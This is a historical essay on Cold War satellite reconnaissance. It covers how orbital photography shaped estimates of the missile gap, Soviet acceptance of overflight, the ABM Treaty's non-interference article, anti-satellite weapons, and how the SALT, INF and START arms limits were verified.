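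Fears of a missile gap shrank, but the effect on missile building is harder to see. The best evidence of restraint concerns Minuteman, the main American ICBM of the 1960s. Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force first wanted several thousand and later asked for 2,000, while he and McNamara recommended 1,000. They would have found it harder to hold to that number if the CIA had still been predicting 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963 and the Air Force 700.

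Even so, 1,000 missiles was eight times 125, the highest number of Soviet launchers that the September 1961 estimate projected for mid-1963. In his speech advertising American superiority, Gilpatric also announced faster deliveries of missile submarines and a larger production capacity for Minuteman. In a 1967 speech in San Francisco, McNamara said the United States had been unsure what the Soviet Union would build next and had insured itself against a large build-up. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, it would not have needed so large an arsenal.

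The disclosure may have made matters worse on the Soviet side. Khrushchev now knew that Washington had seen through his bluff, and in 1962 he began sending nuclear missiles to Cuba. Roger Hilsman, who then ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, later argued that the two events were connected. This is plausible because the Soviet Union had 38 operational ICBM launchers in mid-1962, but hundreds of launchers for shorter-range missiles that could not reach the United States from Soviet soil. It planned to put about 40 of these launchers in Cuba, which would have roughly doubled the number of land-based missiles it could fire at American territory.

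Khrushchev said that he wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion. He had reason to expect one, since the United States had backed a landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. Gilpatric thought the deployment was an important tactical step that would complicate the United States' dealings with its allies and over Berlin, but he told an interviewer for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he did not regard it as "a major strategic move".

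Khrushchev could have wanted both to defend Cuba and to correct the nuclear imbalance. Troops and short-range weapons might have been enough to deter an invasion, so his choice of missiles that could reach American cities suggests that the imbalance mattered to him. It is less clear how much the American disclosure influenced him, because he had known all along how few ICBMs he had and might have wanted missiles in Cuba even without it.

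### Present forces and future forces

The September 1961 estimate also predicted that the Soviet Union would have 75 to 125 operational ICBM launchers in mid-1963. The actual number was 91. Analysts could forecast about two years ahead because a launch complex took roughly that long to build, so most of the launchers due by then were already under construction or soon would be. They declined to give a figure for any later date.

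By October 1963 the agencies had identified 18 ICBM complexes with about 220 launchers, finished and unfinished. They made a bolder forecast this time, predicting 400 to 700 operational launchers by mid-1969. They reasoned that the Soviet economy was under strain, that Khrushchev favoured civilian spending, and that Moscow did not seem to be trying to match the United States. As late as 1965 McNamara said publicly that the Soviet Union was not seeking a force as large as the American one. But Khrushchev had lost power in October 1964, and his successors built quickly, reaching about 1,000 ICBM launchers by mid-1969. Satellites photographed the new silos during construction, but could not have revealed them in 1963, before the digging had started.

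Albert Wohlstetter made these errors famous in 1974 with his article *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* In 1959, as a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, he had warned that American bombers were dangerously vulnerable. According to Kaplan, RAND's analysts at that time saw only the high Air Force forecasts and did not know that other agencies expected far fewer missiles. The 1974 article compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had published since 1962 with what the Soviet Union went on to deploy. Even the top of the predicted range was usually too low. Wohlstetter used this to attack the common belief that the United States drove the arms race by exaggerating Soviet plans.

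His figures show that American forecasters could err in either direction, but his starting date favoured his argument. It excluded the forecasts made between 1957 and 1961, which had been far too high.

In 1976 the director of the CIA, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts use secret intelligence to write a rival assessment. They became known as Team B, and the historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet aims. The panel accused the CIA of relying too heavily on what it could count and of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It believed that Moscow was seeking superiority and that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war.

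The CIA and Team B largely agreed on the number of Soviet silos, but disagreed about how accurate the missiles were, what Soviet leaders wanted and what they would build next. Team B's forecasts were also unreliable. It predicted about 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new system for detecting submarines without using sound, yet suggested that one might already be in service. The Air Force had reasoned similarly about missile bases in 1960.

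## Why did each side let the other's satellites pass overhead?

In 1960 the Soviet Union could shoot down a U-2, but it had no weapon that could reach a satellite. Moscow protested against both, but within a few years it had largely stopped protesting against the satellites, and in 1972 it signed a treaty promising not to interfere with them.

### Objections at the United Nations

A state controls the airspace above its territory, but in 1960 no treaty defined where airspace ended. Muszyński-Sulima argues that the Soviet Union itself set the precedent for free passage in 1957, when Sputnik crossed the United States several times without American permission. After that, Moscow could hardly claim that a satellite needed permission to pass overhead. But Sputnik carried no camera, so Soviet diplomats could accept free passage and still object to photography.

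The Soviet Union objected to reconnaissance satellites privately at first, in 1961 and early 1962, according to the NRO's *The National Reconnaissance Program*, a secret paper from the late 1960s. In September 1962 the Soviet representative submitted a draft declaration on the use of outer space to a United Nations committee. The newspaper report *Russia Proposes World Space Pact* describes the proposal as it stood in April 1963, when one of its principles was that using satellites to collect intelligence was "incompatible with the objectives of mankind".

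President Kennedy had already ordered a review to make sure that no agreement on space restricted American reconnaissance. Under the policy he approved in July 1962, the United States would not declare the purpose of every satellite, announce every launch in advance or let foreigners inspect satellites before launch. It would also reject any definition of the peaceful uses of space that left out observation.

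The Soviet Union gave way in the autumn of 1963. On 13 December the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963) without a vote. The principles neither banned nor expressly permitted observation from space.

### Khrushchev offers to show his pictures

By then the Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites. It launched them under the name Cosmos, officially for scientific research, but the CIA worked out that many were for reconnaissance because they passed over the United States in daylight, stayed steady enough for a good camera, and were brought back to Earth. In a memorandum of June 1964, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume X, National Security Policy*, CIA analysts counted as many as 12 reconnaissance flights since 1962, at a cost of perhaps $500 million to $700 million.

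That was a lot to spend on photographing a country as open as the United States. The analysts thought the photographs were mainly for aiming missiles, which requires knowing exactly where the target lies in relation to the launch site. The CIA judged that the Soviet Union was less likely to attack an American satellite now that it had satellites of its own to lose.

Khrushchev was more relaxed about satellites than his diplomats. In Paris in May 1960, he suggested that he would not have minded if the Americans had used a satellite instead of a U-2. In July 1963, he told Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, that the Soviet Union was photographing the United States, and offered to show him the pictures. He raised the subject again in 1964 with the American columnist Drew Pearson and the former senator William Benton.

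Khrushchev made these remarks while American U-2s were still flying over Cuba and he was threatening to shoot one down. He argued that the flights were unnecessary because the United States had satellites. Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, thought Khrushchev also wanted to establish that satellites made most disarmament inspections unnecessary. That would have suited the Soviet government, which had been resisting foreign inspectors since the Open Skies proposal.

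Hughes warned against reading too much into Khrushchev's remarks, which the Soviet press never printed. He thought Moscow was reluctant to tell its own citizens that the Americans could see into their country. Khrushchev's successors did not repeat the remarks, even informally. The State Department's *Political Aspects of Disclosure of Space Reconnaissance Capabilities* (1966) said that the Soviet Union had "muted -- though not retracted --" its challenge.

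Having its own satellites probably helped change the Soviet position, but it was not enough by itself, because Moscow was still trying to outlaw satellite reconnaissance in April 1963, the year after its first successful flights. In the CIA's *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance* (1964), American officials thought the Soviets were prepared to live with American satellites for the moment, partly because they had no feasible way to stop them. In a study attached to the memorandum, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency noted that satellites now effectively provided the coverage Eisenhower had asked for in his 1955 Open Skies proposal. Moscow had rejected that proposal, but it could tolerate similar coverage by satellite without signing an agreement.

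### A secret both governments knew

The United States refused to admit that it had reconnaissance satellites until 1978. Some officials had doubted from the beginning that this was wise. In 1959 Richard Leghorn, whose company made CORONA's camera, argued that secrecy made the satellites look like espionage, which was the worst basis for defending them. But the intelligence agencies concluded in August 1960 that an admission would force the Soviet Union to react. Richelson (2007), in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976*, traces how supporters of secrecy kept prevailing.

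The U-2 affair gave some support to the case for keeping satellite reconnaissance quiet. Khrushchev had known about the flights for almost four years, but the Paris summit collapsed only after one became a public humiliation. A leader who knows privately that foreign satellites are photographing his country can ignore them, but if the foreign government announces it, he may have to respond or look weak.

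In March 1962 the Pentagon restricted information about all military space programmes so that reconnaissance launches would not stand out. That July's policy told officials never to use the term "reconnaissance satellite" in public, but still to seek wider public acceptance of photography from space. In a later paper, the NRO credited this approach with "gradual tacit acceptance" abroad. The agency had an interest in defending its secrecy, and the paper does not show that an announcement would have caused a crisis. But the policy did avoid forcing Soviet leaders to respond publicly.

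In 1964, Roswell Gilpatric, who had announced American missile superiority in 1961, planned to write about satellite reconnaissance for the New York Times. Officials decided to delay the article, although Khrushchev was already discussing the satellites with visitors.

Arms control made the secrecy harder to sustain. In 1968 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was convinced that Moscow would never accept inspectors on its territory. It wanted to rely on satellites instead and to tell both the Soviets and the American public about them. The intelligence agencies objected that disclosure could not be undone, and American negotiators were told to speak only of "national means of verification".

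Thomas Paine, who ran NASA, suggested another solution in May 1969, an openly acknowledged satellite system built only to check the treaty. Neither government would have to reveal anything about its secret satellites. If a secret satellite found a violation, the United States could use the open system as the public basis for its complaint. The Space Review reports that the U.S. government turned the idea down. The system would have let Congress and the public judge whether a treaty was verifiable, which they could not do if nobody would tell them how it would be verified. But it would also have required Moscow to publicly accept satellites passing overhead, which it had so far accepted without saying so.

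President Jimmy Carter publicly acknowledged America's photographic satellites on 1 October 1978, in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center. According to the National Security Archive (2007), his administration wanted to persuade doubters that it could monitor Soviet compliance with arms agreements. Richard Nixon's administration had considered the same step in 1972. Carter declassified little more than the "fact of" photographic reconnaissance, the phrase used in the CIA's *Reactions to the President's Acknowledgment of the Fact of Satellite Photoreconnaissance* (1978). The satellites' capabilities stayed secret. The arms talks continued after the admission, and the two countries signed the SALT II treaty the following June. Moscow had already accepted the satellites in writing in the 1972 SALT I agreements, which used the term "national technical means of verification".

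### Article XII

It had done so in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, which limited defences against ballistic missiles. Article XII has three paragraphs.

The first paragraph of Article XII of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty provides that each party will use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal" to check compliance, in line with generally recognised principles of international law. This made spying on the other side's missile defences a recognised part of the treaty.

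In the second paragraph, each party promises not to interfere with the other's national technical means. The promise covers only means that operate in accordance with the first paragraph, so a government could try to justify interference by arguing that a particular satellite broke international law.

The third forbids "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by these means, though neither party has to change its current practices for building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep the roof, but putting up a new cover to hide a missile defence site from satellites would be a violation.

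The article does not mention satellites or define interference. Shooting down a satellite would obviously count, but it is less clear whether shining a laser at its camera for a few seconds would. The word "deliberate" is also hard to apply, because a photograph can show a new cover over a building site but not whether the builders wanted to hide the work or keep snow off it.

American negotiators had tried to remove one of the ambiguities by planning to put on record a statement that neither side would have to change how it currently operated its national technical means. The Soviet delegation first agreed not to respond, but in February 1972 it warned that it would reply that Article XII was adequate and needed no interpretation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted both sides to agree on a statement that current practices were legal, while the State Department and the CIA preferred no formal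 statement. Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the NRO, recorded the worry that without a formal statement Moscow might later challenge the satellites or American listening posts in other countries.

The vague wording nonetheless had advantages for both governments. The United States could keep its satellites secret and replace them with better ones. In 1969 Captain John Meceda of the NRO had warned that if more exact rules made a change in a satellite's known features grounds for complaint, the Soviets could challenge the first HEXAGON, which would carry four film capsules instead of the two on earlier satellites. Leaving "national technical means" undefined avoided this problem.

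The Soviet Union did not have to admit to its own reconnaissance satellites or explain to its citizens why it was letting American ones photograph the country. It also gained protection for its satellites, which its negotiators had said in 1970 that they wanted. But the two sides had no agreed test for what counted as interference.

### Weapons against satellites

Both countries were preparing to attack satellites well before they signed the treaty. From 1964 the United States kept nuclear-armed Thor missiles on Johnston Island in the Pacific that could destroy satellites in low orbit. The Soviet Union developed a satellite that flew close to its target and exploded. In October 1970, while the arms talks were under way, it launched Cosmos 373 as a target and sent Cosmos 374 and 375 to intercept it.

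News of the tests leaked, and French newspapers reported that someone had interfered with an American satellite. The NRO found no sign of this, but the reports made NATO members worry that the agreement might not contain a specific promise of non-interference.

Article XII contained that promise but did not ban anti-satellite weapons, and a country could test one on its own target satellite without interfering with another country's. The Soviet Union stopped its tests after December 1971 and resumed them in February 1976. In January 1977, two days before leaving office, President Gerald Ford ordered the development of a new American anti-satellite weapon.

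Ford's officials worried about the safety of American satellites, but also about the satellites the Soviet Union was using to find American warships, which could help it aim missiles at them in a war. The US Navy wanted a way to destroy those satellites. Both countries had an interest in protecting the satellites that checked treaties, but each also had reasons to want to attack others. Banning anti-satellite weapons would have protected both kinds.

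Carter continued work on the anti-satellite weapon and opened talks on limiting such systems. Negotiators met in Helsinki in June 1978 and in Bern and Vienna in 1979. The Soviets wanted the right to act against satellites they considered hostile, and objected to the American space shuttle as a possible weapon. The Americans wanted protection for their allies' satellites as well as their own. These issues were still unsettled when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the talks. In September 1985 an American fighter launched a missile that destroyed an old American satellite, but Congress restricted further tests and the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 1988.

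Neither side is known to have destroyed one of the other's satellites. Article XII of the ABM Treaty may have helped, but each side also knew that the other could retaliate and that an attack on the other's satellites might look like the start of a nuclear war. This restraint was never tested in a war between the two countries, when the temptation to attack would have been greatest.

### The threat in 2025–2026

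Reconnaissance satellites are physically easier to attack today than they were in 1972. They fly in low, predictable orbits, and China, the United States, India and Russia have all used missiles to destroy their own satellites since 2007. Russia's test in November 2021 left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. In May 2024 American officials said Russia had placed a probable anti-satellite weapon in the same orbit as a US government satellite.

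They also said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon with a nuclear warhead, which Russia denied. Such a weapon could disable many satellites at once. When the United States exploded a nuclear device about 250 miles above the Pacific in July 1962, the radiation damaged several satellites over the following months. Russia would probably lose satellites of its own in such an attack, but it depends on them less than the United States does.

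Having many satellites now offers some protection against other weapons. Since May 2024 the NRO has launched more than a hundred small satellites, and private companies sell images of most of the world, so an attacker could no longer blind the United States by destroying two or three spacecraft. In peacetime, an attacker is more likely to jam a satellite's radio link or dazzle its camera with a laser, because this leaves no debris and the attacker can deny it.

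The legal protection has weakened. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, repeated the promise not to interfere with satellites, but it expired in February 2026. China has never made that promise to the United States in an arms control treaty.

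## How did satellites make the first arms limits verifiable?

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and led to two agreements on offensive nuclear weapons, an interim agreement in May 1972 (part of SALT I) and the SALT II treaty in June 1979. The Soviet Union would not admit inspectors, so each side had to check compliance with its own satellites, radars and listening posts. Negotiators therefore limited objects that showed up in photographs. Where the photographs were ambiguous, they agreed in advance how to count the objects.

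### Why SALT I limited launchers

The interim agreement was to last five years. It froze the number of ICBM silos and let each side add launch tubes on submarines only by scrapping older launchers. The ceilings, as given in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, were:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
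| Submarine launch tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

The United States could reach 710 submarine missile tubes by giving up 54 old ICBM launchers, keeping its total at 1,710. It accepted lower ceilings than the Soviet Union partly because the Soviets were adding about 200 ICBMs a year, while the American missile force had not grown since 1967. The United States also had more long-range bombers, which the agreement did not limit, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

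Neither side tried to limit the missiles themselves. Around 1966, American planners had switched their attention from missiles to launchers, which were easier to monitor because missiles and warheads could be kept indoors, out of sight. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner on the joint body that handled compliance complaints, gave this explanation in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

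Robert Perry (1977), in *Breakout Warning*, a secret RAND Corporation report, traces the idea that satellites could verify limits on launchers to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which made the case in 1965. By 1967 President Johnson had accepted satellite verification as a basis for informal talks with Moscow. The CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were not yet convinced. The Chiefs doubted that satellites would detect violations early enough for an effective response, and feared that a public accusation based on photographs would reveal how the United States had obtained them.

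Missile-carrying vehicles were much harder to count than silos. The United States therefore wanted to ban mobile ICBMs, but the two sides could not agree (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The American delegation could only state that it would consider deploying such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

The American proposals also relied on HEXAGON, a satellite that had not yet flown. The Nixon administration cancelled it in the spring of 1969 to save money. Roland Inlow, the CIA analyst from the missile gap debate, wrote a series of papers showing that the proposals assumed the US would have HEXAGON's wide-area photographs. The Space Review reports that Nixon reversed the decision. HEXAGON first flew in June 1971, less than a year before Nixon signed SALT I.

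Silos were easy to count, but limiting their size did little to limit the missiles inside. The two sides agreed not to enlarge a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent. They had not settled whether this applied to depth, diameter or both. A silo 15 percent deeper has 15 percent more volume, but one 15 percent larger in both depth and diameter has 52 percent more, because 1.15³ is about 1.52.

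The Soviet Union then began replacing its SS-11 missile (69 cubic metres) with the larger SS-19 (about 100 cubic metres). The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) treats this as proof that the limit had failed, but concedes that American intelligence found no silo enlarged beyond the limit. The United States had declared in 1972 that it would count any missile much larger than the SS-11 as "heavy", a class under tighter limits, but the Soviet Union had never agreed to that definition. SALT II closed the gap in the wording by capping the increase in a silo's volume at 32 percent, the same increase as widening the silo by 15 percent without deepening it.

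### The MIRV problem

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads, each with its own target. The American Minuteman III carried up to three. The United States could add 200 warheads without adding a silo if it replaced 100 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs. Satellite photographs taken with the lids closed would show the same 100 silos before and after the change.

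SALT I did not limit MIRVs. According to Perry, the United States refused to include them because national technical means could not verify such a limit. It was already fitting MIRVs to its missiles, which gave it a lead in warheads and another reason to leave them out.

MIRVs were easier to detect during test flights. After the main rocket burns out, a small powered stage turns towards the first target, releases a warhead, then manoeuvres and releases the next. Radar and telemetry can reveal this sequence. In 1969 American officials considered a ban on releasing several objects in space, which would have ruled out MIRV tests.

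American reconnaissance satellites also released film capsules in space, so Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO looked for a definition that would ban warhead tests but permit the capsules. He considered the time and place of release, the object's weight, its propulsion, and how quickly the air slowed it down. Film capsules usually slowed down much higher in the atmosphere than warheads, but engineers could test a warhead with almost any weight or drag. Allen concluded that none of these features could support a verifiable ban. His colleague Captain Meceda also objected that a ban would stop the United States but not the Soviet Union, because Congress would never pay for secret American tests.

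### Once tested, always counted

SALT II solved much of the problem with a counting rule based on what could be observed. If a country had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targeted warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even one that carried a single warhead. Similarly, once a country had developed and tested a type of launcher for MIRVed missiles, all launchers of that type counted as launchers of MIRVed missiles, except those used only for tests and training.

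The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979) gives each side's ceiling as 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers in total, falling to 2,250 from 1981. Up to 1,320 of these could be MIRVed launchers or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Of those 1,320, no more than 1,200 could be MIRVed missile launchers, including no more than 820 MIRVed ICBM launchers.

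For existing types of ICBM, the treaty also capped the number of warheads per missile at the largest number already tested. For the Soviet Union this meant ten on the SS-18, six on the SS-19 and four on the SS-17. The Soviet Union could have only 308 heavy missiles, a category that included the SS-18. It could therefore put the most warheads on these three types by deploying 308 SS-18s with ten each and 512 SS-19s with six each, for a total of 6,152. American analysts could calculate this maximum without seeing the warheads. However, each side could also introduce one new type of ICBM with up to ten warheads.

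A country might still try to practise for more warheads than it released in a test, so the treaty counted every release manoeuvre, whether or not a warhead came off. A country might also test a powerful missile with one small warhead, leaving room to add others later. For an existing single-warhead ICBM with a device for aiming the warhead, the treaty required the warhead to weigh at least half of the missile's throw-weight, which is the combined weight of its warheads, aiming equipment and decoys. A second warhead of the same weight would then not fit within the throw-weight.

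President Carter had raised a similar worry with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, in September 1977. He said that a country could test a new missile and later fit it with MIRVs from another type. Gromyko asked since when the United States had been technically underdeveloped. He thought American instruments could easily tell the two kinds of test apart.

### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The type rule was hard to apply at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* described the problem to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, in 1976. The fields had 180 silos, all of the type that American analysts associated with the MIRVed SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s and others held SS-11s, which were not MIRVed, but the United States had no hard evidence of how many held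 each.

Soviet negotiators had just agreed to count all other launchers of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 as MIRVed, but wanted these two fields treated as a special case. They said that more of the 180 silos held missiles without MIRVs than missiles with them. The United States could not confirm this, so accepting the exception would mean taking Moscow's word for the number.

At his meeting with Carter, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gromyko agreed to count all the launchers at both fields within the limit of 820, in return for an American assurance that there would be no separate limit on MIRVed heavy missiles. He described the decision as painful. He called the question "artificially contrived", because in his view MIRVed launchers had features that satellites could observe. If the Soviet account was true, at least 91 of the 180 silos held missiles without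 MIRVs, and counting them took up at least 11 percent of the Soviet allowance for MIRVed missiles.

Verification without inspectors led to some overcounting, because a silo that looked like a MIRV launcher would count as one. This gave each government a reason to make its launchers easier to tell apart.

### Differences visible from orbit

SALT II made this a requirement for future construction. If either side built or substantially altered launchers after the treaty took effect, those for MIRVed missiles had to look different from the others on the outside. Submarines with MIRVed missiles likewise had to look different from those without them.

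The rule for aircraft was stricter. A plane that resembled a heavy bomber was left out of the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed it could not do a bomber's job. Sealing the bomb bay might qualify, but painting a stripe on the plane would not, because it could still drop bombs. The Soviet Union had 31 tanker aircraft of the same type as one of its bombers and promised to alter them within six months after the treaty took effect.

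The Soviet Union also had trouble telling American silos apart. In November 1978 its negotiators complained that they could not distinguish silos for the Minuteman II, which had one warhead, from those for the Minuteman III. Shelters over some of the silos made this harder. The United States had used shelters since 1962 to protect construction work from the weather, but in 1973 it introduced much larger ones of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for up to four weeks.

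Moscow argued that the shelters amounted to deliberate concealment, which both SALT I agreements prohibited. The United States denied intending to conceal anything, but cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. SALT II then banned any shelter over a silo that impeded verification. Graybeal thought this was the only Soviet complaint about SALT I with real substance.

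The United States won a similar argument. In early 1977 its satellites photographed a large net over a silo being converted at a Soviet test range. American officials complained that the net could hide that the silo was being enlarged. Soviet officials replied that the agreement did not apply to the work, but later removed the net.

### The dispute over coded telemetry

Several SALT II limits depended on quantities that photographs could not show. Each side could introduce only one new type of ICBM, and a missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent from that of existing types. Analysts estimated the weights from telemetry, which Soviet engineers had begun to encrypt.

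The treaty let each side transmit test data in any form, including code, unless withholding the data impeded verification. It did not list the measurements that had to stay readable. The rule was very hard to enforce because the United States could not prove that a coded signal mattered without revealing what it had previously been able to measure. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violating the rule. It also said that the SS-25 missile was a forbidden second new type, while Moscow insisted that it was a permitted modernisation of an older missile.

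Encryption had already caused an argument over the SS-20, a mobile missile with too short a range to count as an ICBM. It used the first two stages of the SS-16, an ICBM. The Heritage Foundation reported that the Soviet Union had encrypted the SS-20's telemetry, but that Americans had decoded some of it and concluded that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast and could reach another continent if it carried fuel instead. The State Department replied that there was no sign of such a change and that the United States would detect the necessary tests. SALT II dealt with the risk by banning the SS-16, including production of its third stage.

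### Were satellites only counting holes in the ground?

Critics complained that SALT limited launchers instead of the missiles themselves. In 1980 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* argued that this almost invited breakout, a rapid move past an agreed limit before the other side can respond. It described a Soviet exercise in which crews practiced reloading as many as forty SS-18 silos, moving the real equipment but stopping short of a mass launch. SALT II banned rapid-reload systems and the storage of extra missiles at launch sites, but it did not limit how many missiles a country could build and keep elsewhere.

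Satellite images did not always show what a silo was for. In 1973 the United States found about 150 new Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design. Moscow said they were underground control posts for launch crews, but according to the Heritage Foundation, their doors and suspension equipment were much like those of missile silos. The United States accepted the Soviet explanation in 1977, after a further review of its intelligence. The foundation thought it implausible that Moscow would risk installing 150 illegal missiles where satellites could find them, but worried that Moscow might convert the silos later.

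Some officials who ran the satellites also thought the negotiators were expecting too much. An NRO officer wrote to the agency's deputy director that he had mainly wanted to moderate the "patent optimism" about verification in government studies. He complained that other agencies had been speaking for the NRO about what its satellites could do. Meceda noted that one set of proposals included a limit on throw-weight with no indication of how to verify it. These warnings are more credible because the NRO was playing down its own product, although it could also have used them to argue for more money. It estimated that monitoring an agreement might require two extra HEXAGONs and two extra GAMBITs a year.

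Perry worried more about what might happen before a launcher appeared. A new ICBM took four to eight years to develop and deploy, so the United States had many chances to notice it, but much of the work took place indoors. He found that Soviet concealment increased after 1968 and again after 1972. The United States had few spare satellites, so a failure at the wrong moment could leave a gap in coverage. Perry thought a Soviet breakout might be unlikely, but he judged American means of detecting one "less than adequate" and suggested that future agreements might need on-site inspection.

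### Catching cheating in time

The Carter administration replied to critics that verification did not have to catch every violation. In February 1978 it told the Senate that some cheating might go undetected, but that the United States would discover, in time to respond, any violation large enough to alter the nuclear balance. This standard later became known as effective verification. *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement*, published in Scientific American in February 1979, made the same case.

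Suppose that 300 extra missiles would give a cheating country a real advantage, and that it can secretly install 100 a year, so it needs three years. If its rival detects the programme after one year and needs another eighteen months to respond, verification has worked, even though 100 missiles went undetected for a while. But suppose the cheater first stockpiles 300 missiles and mobile launchers in warehouses, then deploys them all within six months. Even if its rival notices on the first day of deployment, the response will come a year after the cheater gains its advantage.

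The standard therefore suited silos much better than stockpiled missiles. It also allowed disagreement about how much cheating would matter. The United States had thousands of warheads on submarines, so a few dozen extra Soviet silos would not have prevented retaliation. The Heritage Foundation worried less about any single violation than about small violations accumulating and what they showed about Soviet attitudes.

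Satellites caught some violations far too small to alter the nuclear balance. Under SALT I the Soviet Union had to dismantle old launchers as it put new missile submarines into service, and it was due to have dismantled 51 by early 1976. American intelligence saw that it was running late. Before Washington could complain, Soviet officials admitted that the work on 41 launchers was unfinished. They agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until the work was done, and they finished it by June.

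The Senate never voted on SALT II. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked it to delay the debate. Both countries said they would observe the treaty's limits anyway, and they broadly did so until 1986, despite the disputes over telemetry and the SS-25.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The most important violation that satellites caught involved the ABM Treaty, the other half of SALT I. A radar that warns of incoming missiles can also help guide defences against them. Large radars take years to build, so a country with them already in place across its interior would have a head start on the nationwide missile defence that the treaty banned. The treaty therefore required each side to put any new early-warning radar on the edge of its territory, facing outward, and satellites could check both the location and the direction.

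In the summer of 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It stood hundreds of miles from the nearest border and faced north-east, across thousands of miles of Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking spacecraft, a use the treaty allowed anywhere. American analysts pointed out that it looked almost identical to known Soviet early-warning radars and faced a gap in their coverage. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation.

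The Soviet government maintained its explanation for years. In September 1987 it let American congressmen visit the unfinished site, and the following month it suspended construction. In September 1989 it agreed unconditionally to dismantle the radar. The next month the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar openly violated the treaty. Soviet planners appear to have chosen the site largely because building in the permafrost further north would have cost more.

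The satellites met the standard of effective verification because they detected the radar before it could operate, and one radar would not have given the Soviet Union a national missile defence. But builders had been working for some time before anyone in Washington noticed, even though the structure was enormous and stood in the open. The photographs showed where the radar was and which way it faced, but Moscow took six more years to admit what it was for.

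## Why did later treaties need inspectors as well as satellites?

Mobile missiles were harder to monitor by satellite than fixed structures such as the radar near Krasnoyarsk, which stood in the open. By the time an American satellite photographed the radar in 1983, the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles on vehicles that could drive away overnight. If a satellite photographed a missile vehicle at its base one day and an identical vehicle on a forest road the next, analysts could not tell whether they had seen one vehicle or two.

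Workers assembled missiles indoors and shipped them in closed containers, so satellite photographs gave only a rough idea of how many a factory had made. The photographs also could not show how many warheads a particular missile carried. In a monograph, Colonel Richard Shearer of the US Air Force judged the existing means of verification inadequate. He thought the United States could gain by admitting Soviet inspectors even if the Soviet Union did not admit American ones.

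### Factory gates and serial numbers

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two governments exchanged lists of these missiles and their locations, and inspectors from each side checked the lists and watched the other side destroy its missiles.

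A complete ban made photographs easier to interpret, since a single banned missile anywhere was a violation. But the Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a permitted ICBM with a similar first stage. American inspectors were therefore stationed at Votkinsk to check what left the plant. They used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing technical details of permitted ones (Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). Soviet inspectors likewise monitored a plant in Utah.

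The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of July 1991 cut long-range weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol* required each side to report any change in its declared forces, including the location, within five days. For mobile ICBMs, each side also had to give the missile's unique identifier, which worked like a serial number. An inspector who read the same number twice could tell that it was the same missile, and a missile whose number was not on the list was evidence of a violation.

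START I still used counting rules for warheads. It assigned a number to each type of missile, and inspectors could check only that a particular missile carried no more than that, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. For certain new types, the number had to be at least 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down, according to the treaty text published by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor. If a missile could carry 1,100 kilograms and its lightest warhead weighed 100, it counted as having at least four warheads (440 ÷ 100 = 4.4).

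Inspectors had to count warheads without learning how they were built. Under the SS-25 procedure published by the U.S. Department of Defense, they first measured a cover and the rigid rings that held it in shape. Russian escorts then fitted the cover over the front of the missile, and the inspectors could judge from its size whether more than one warhead could fit inside.

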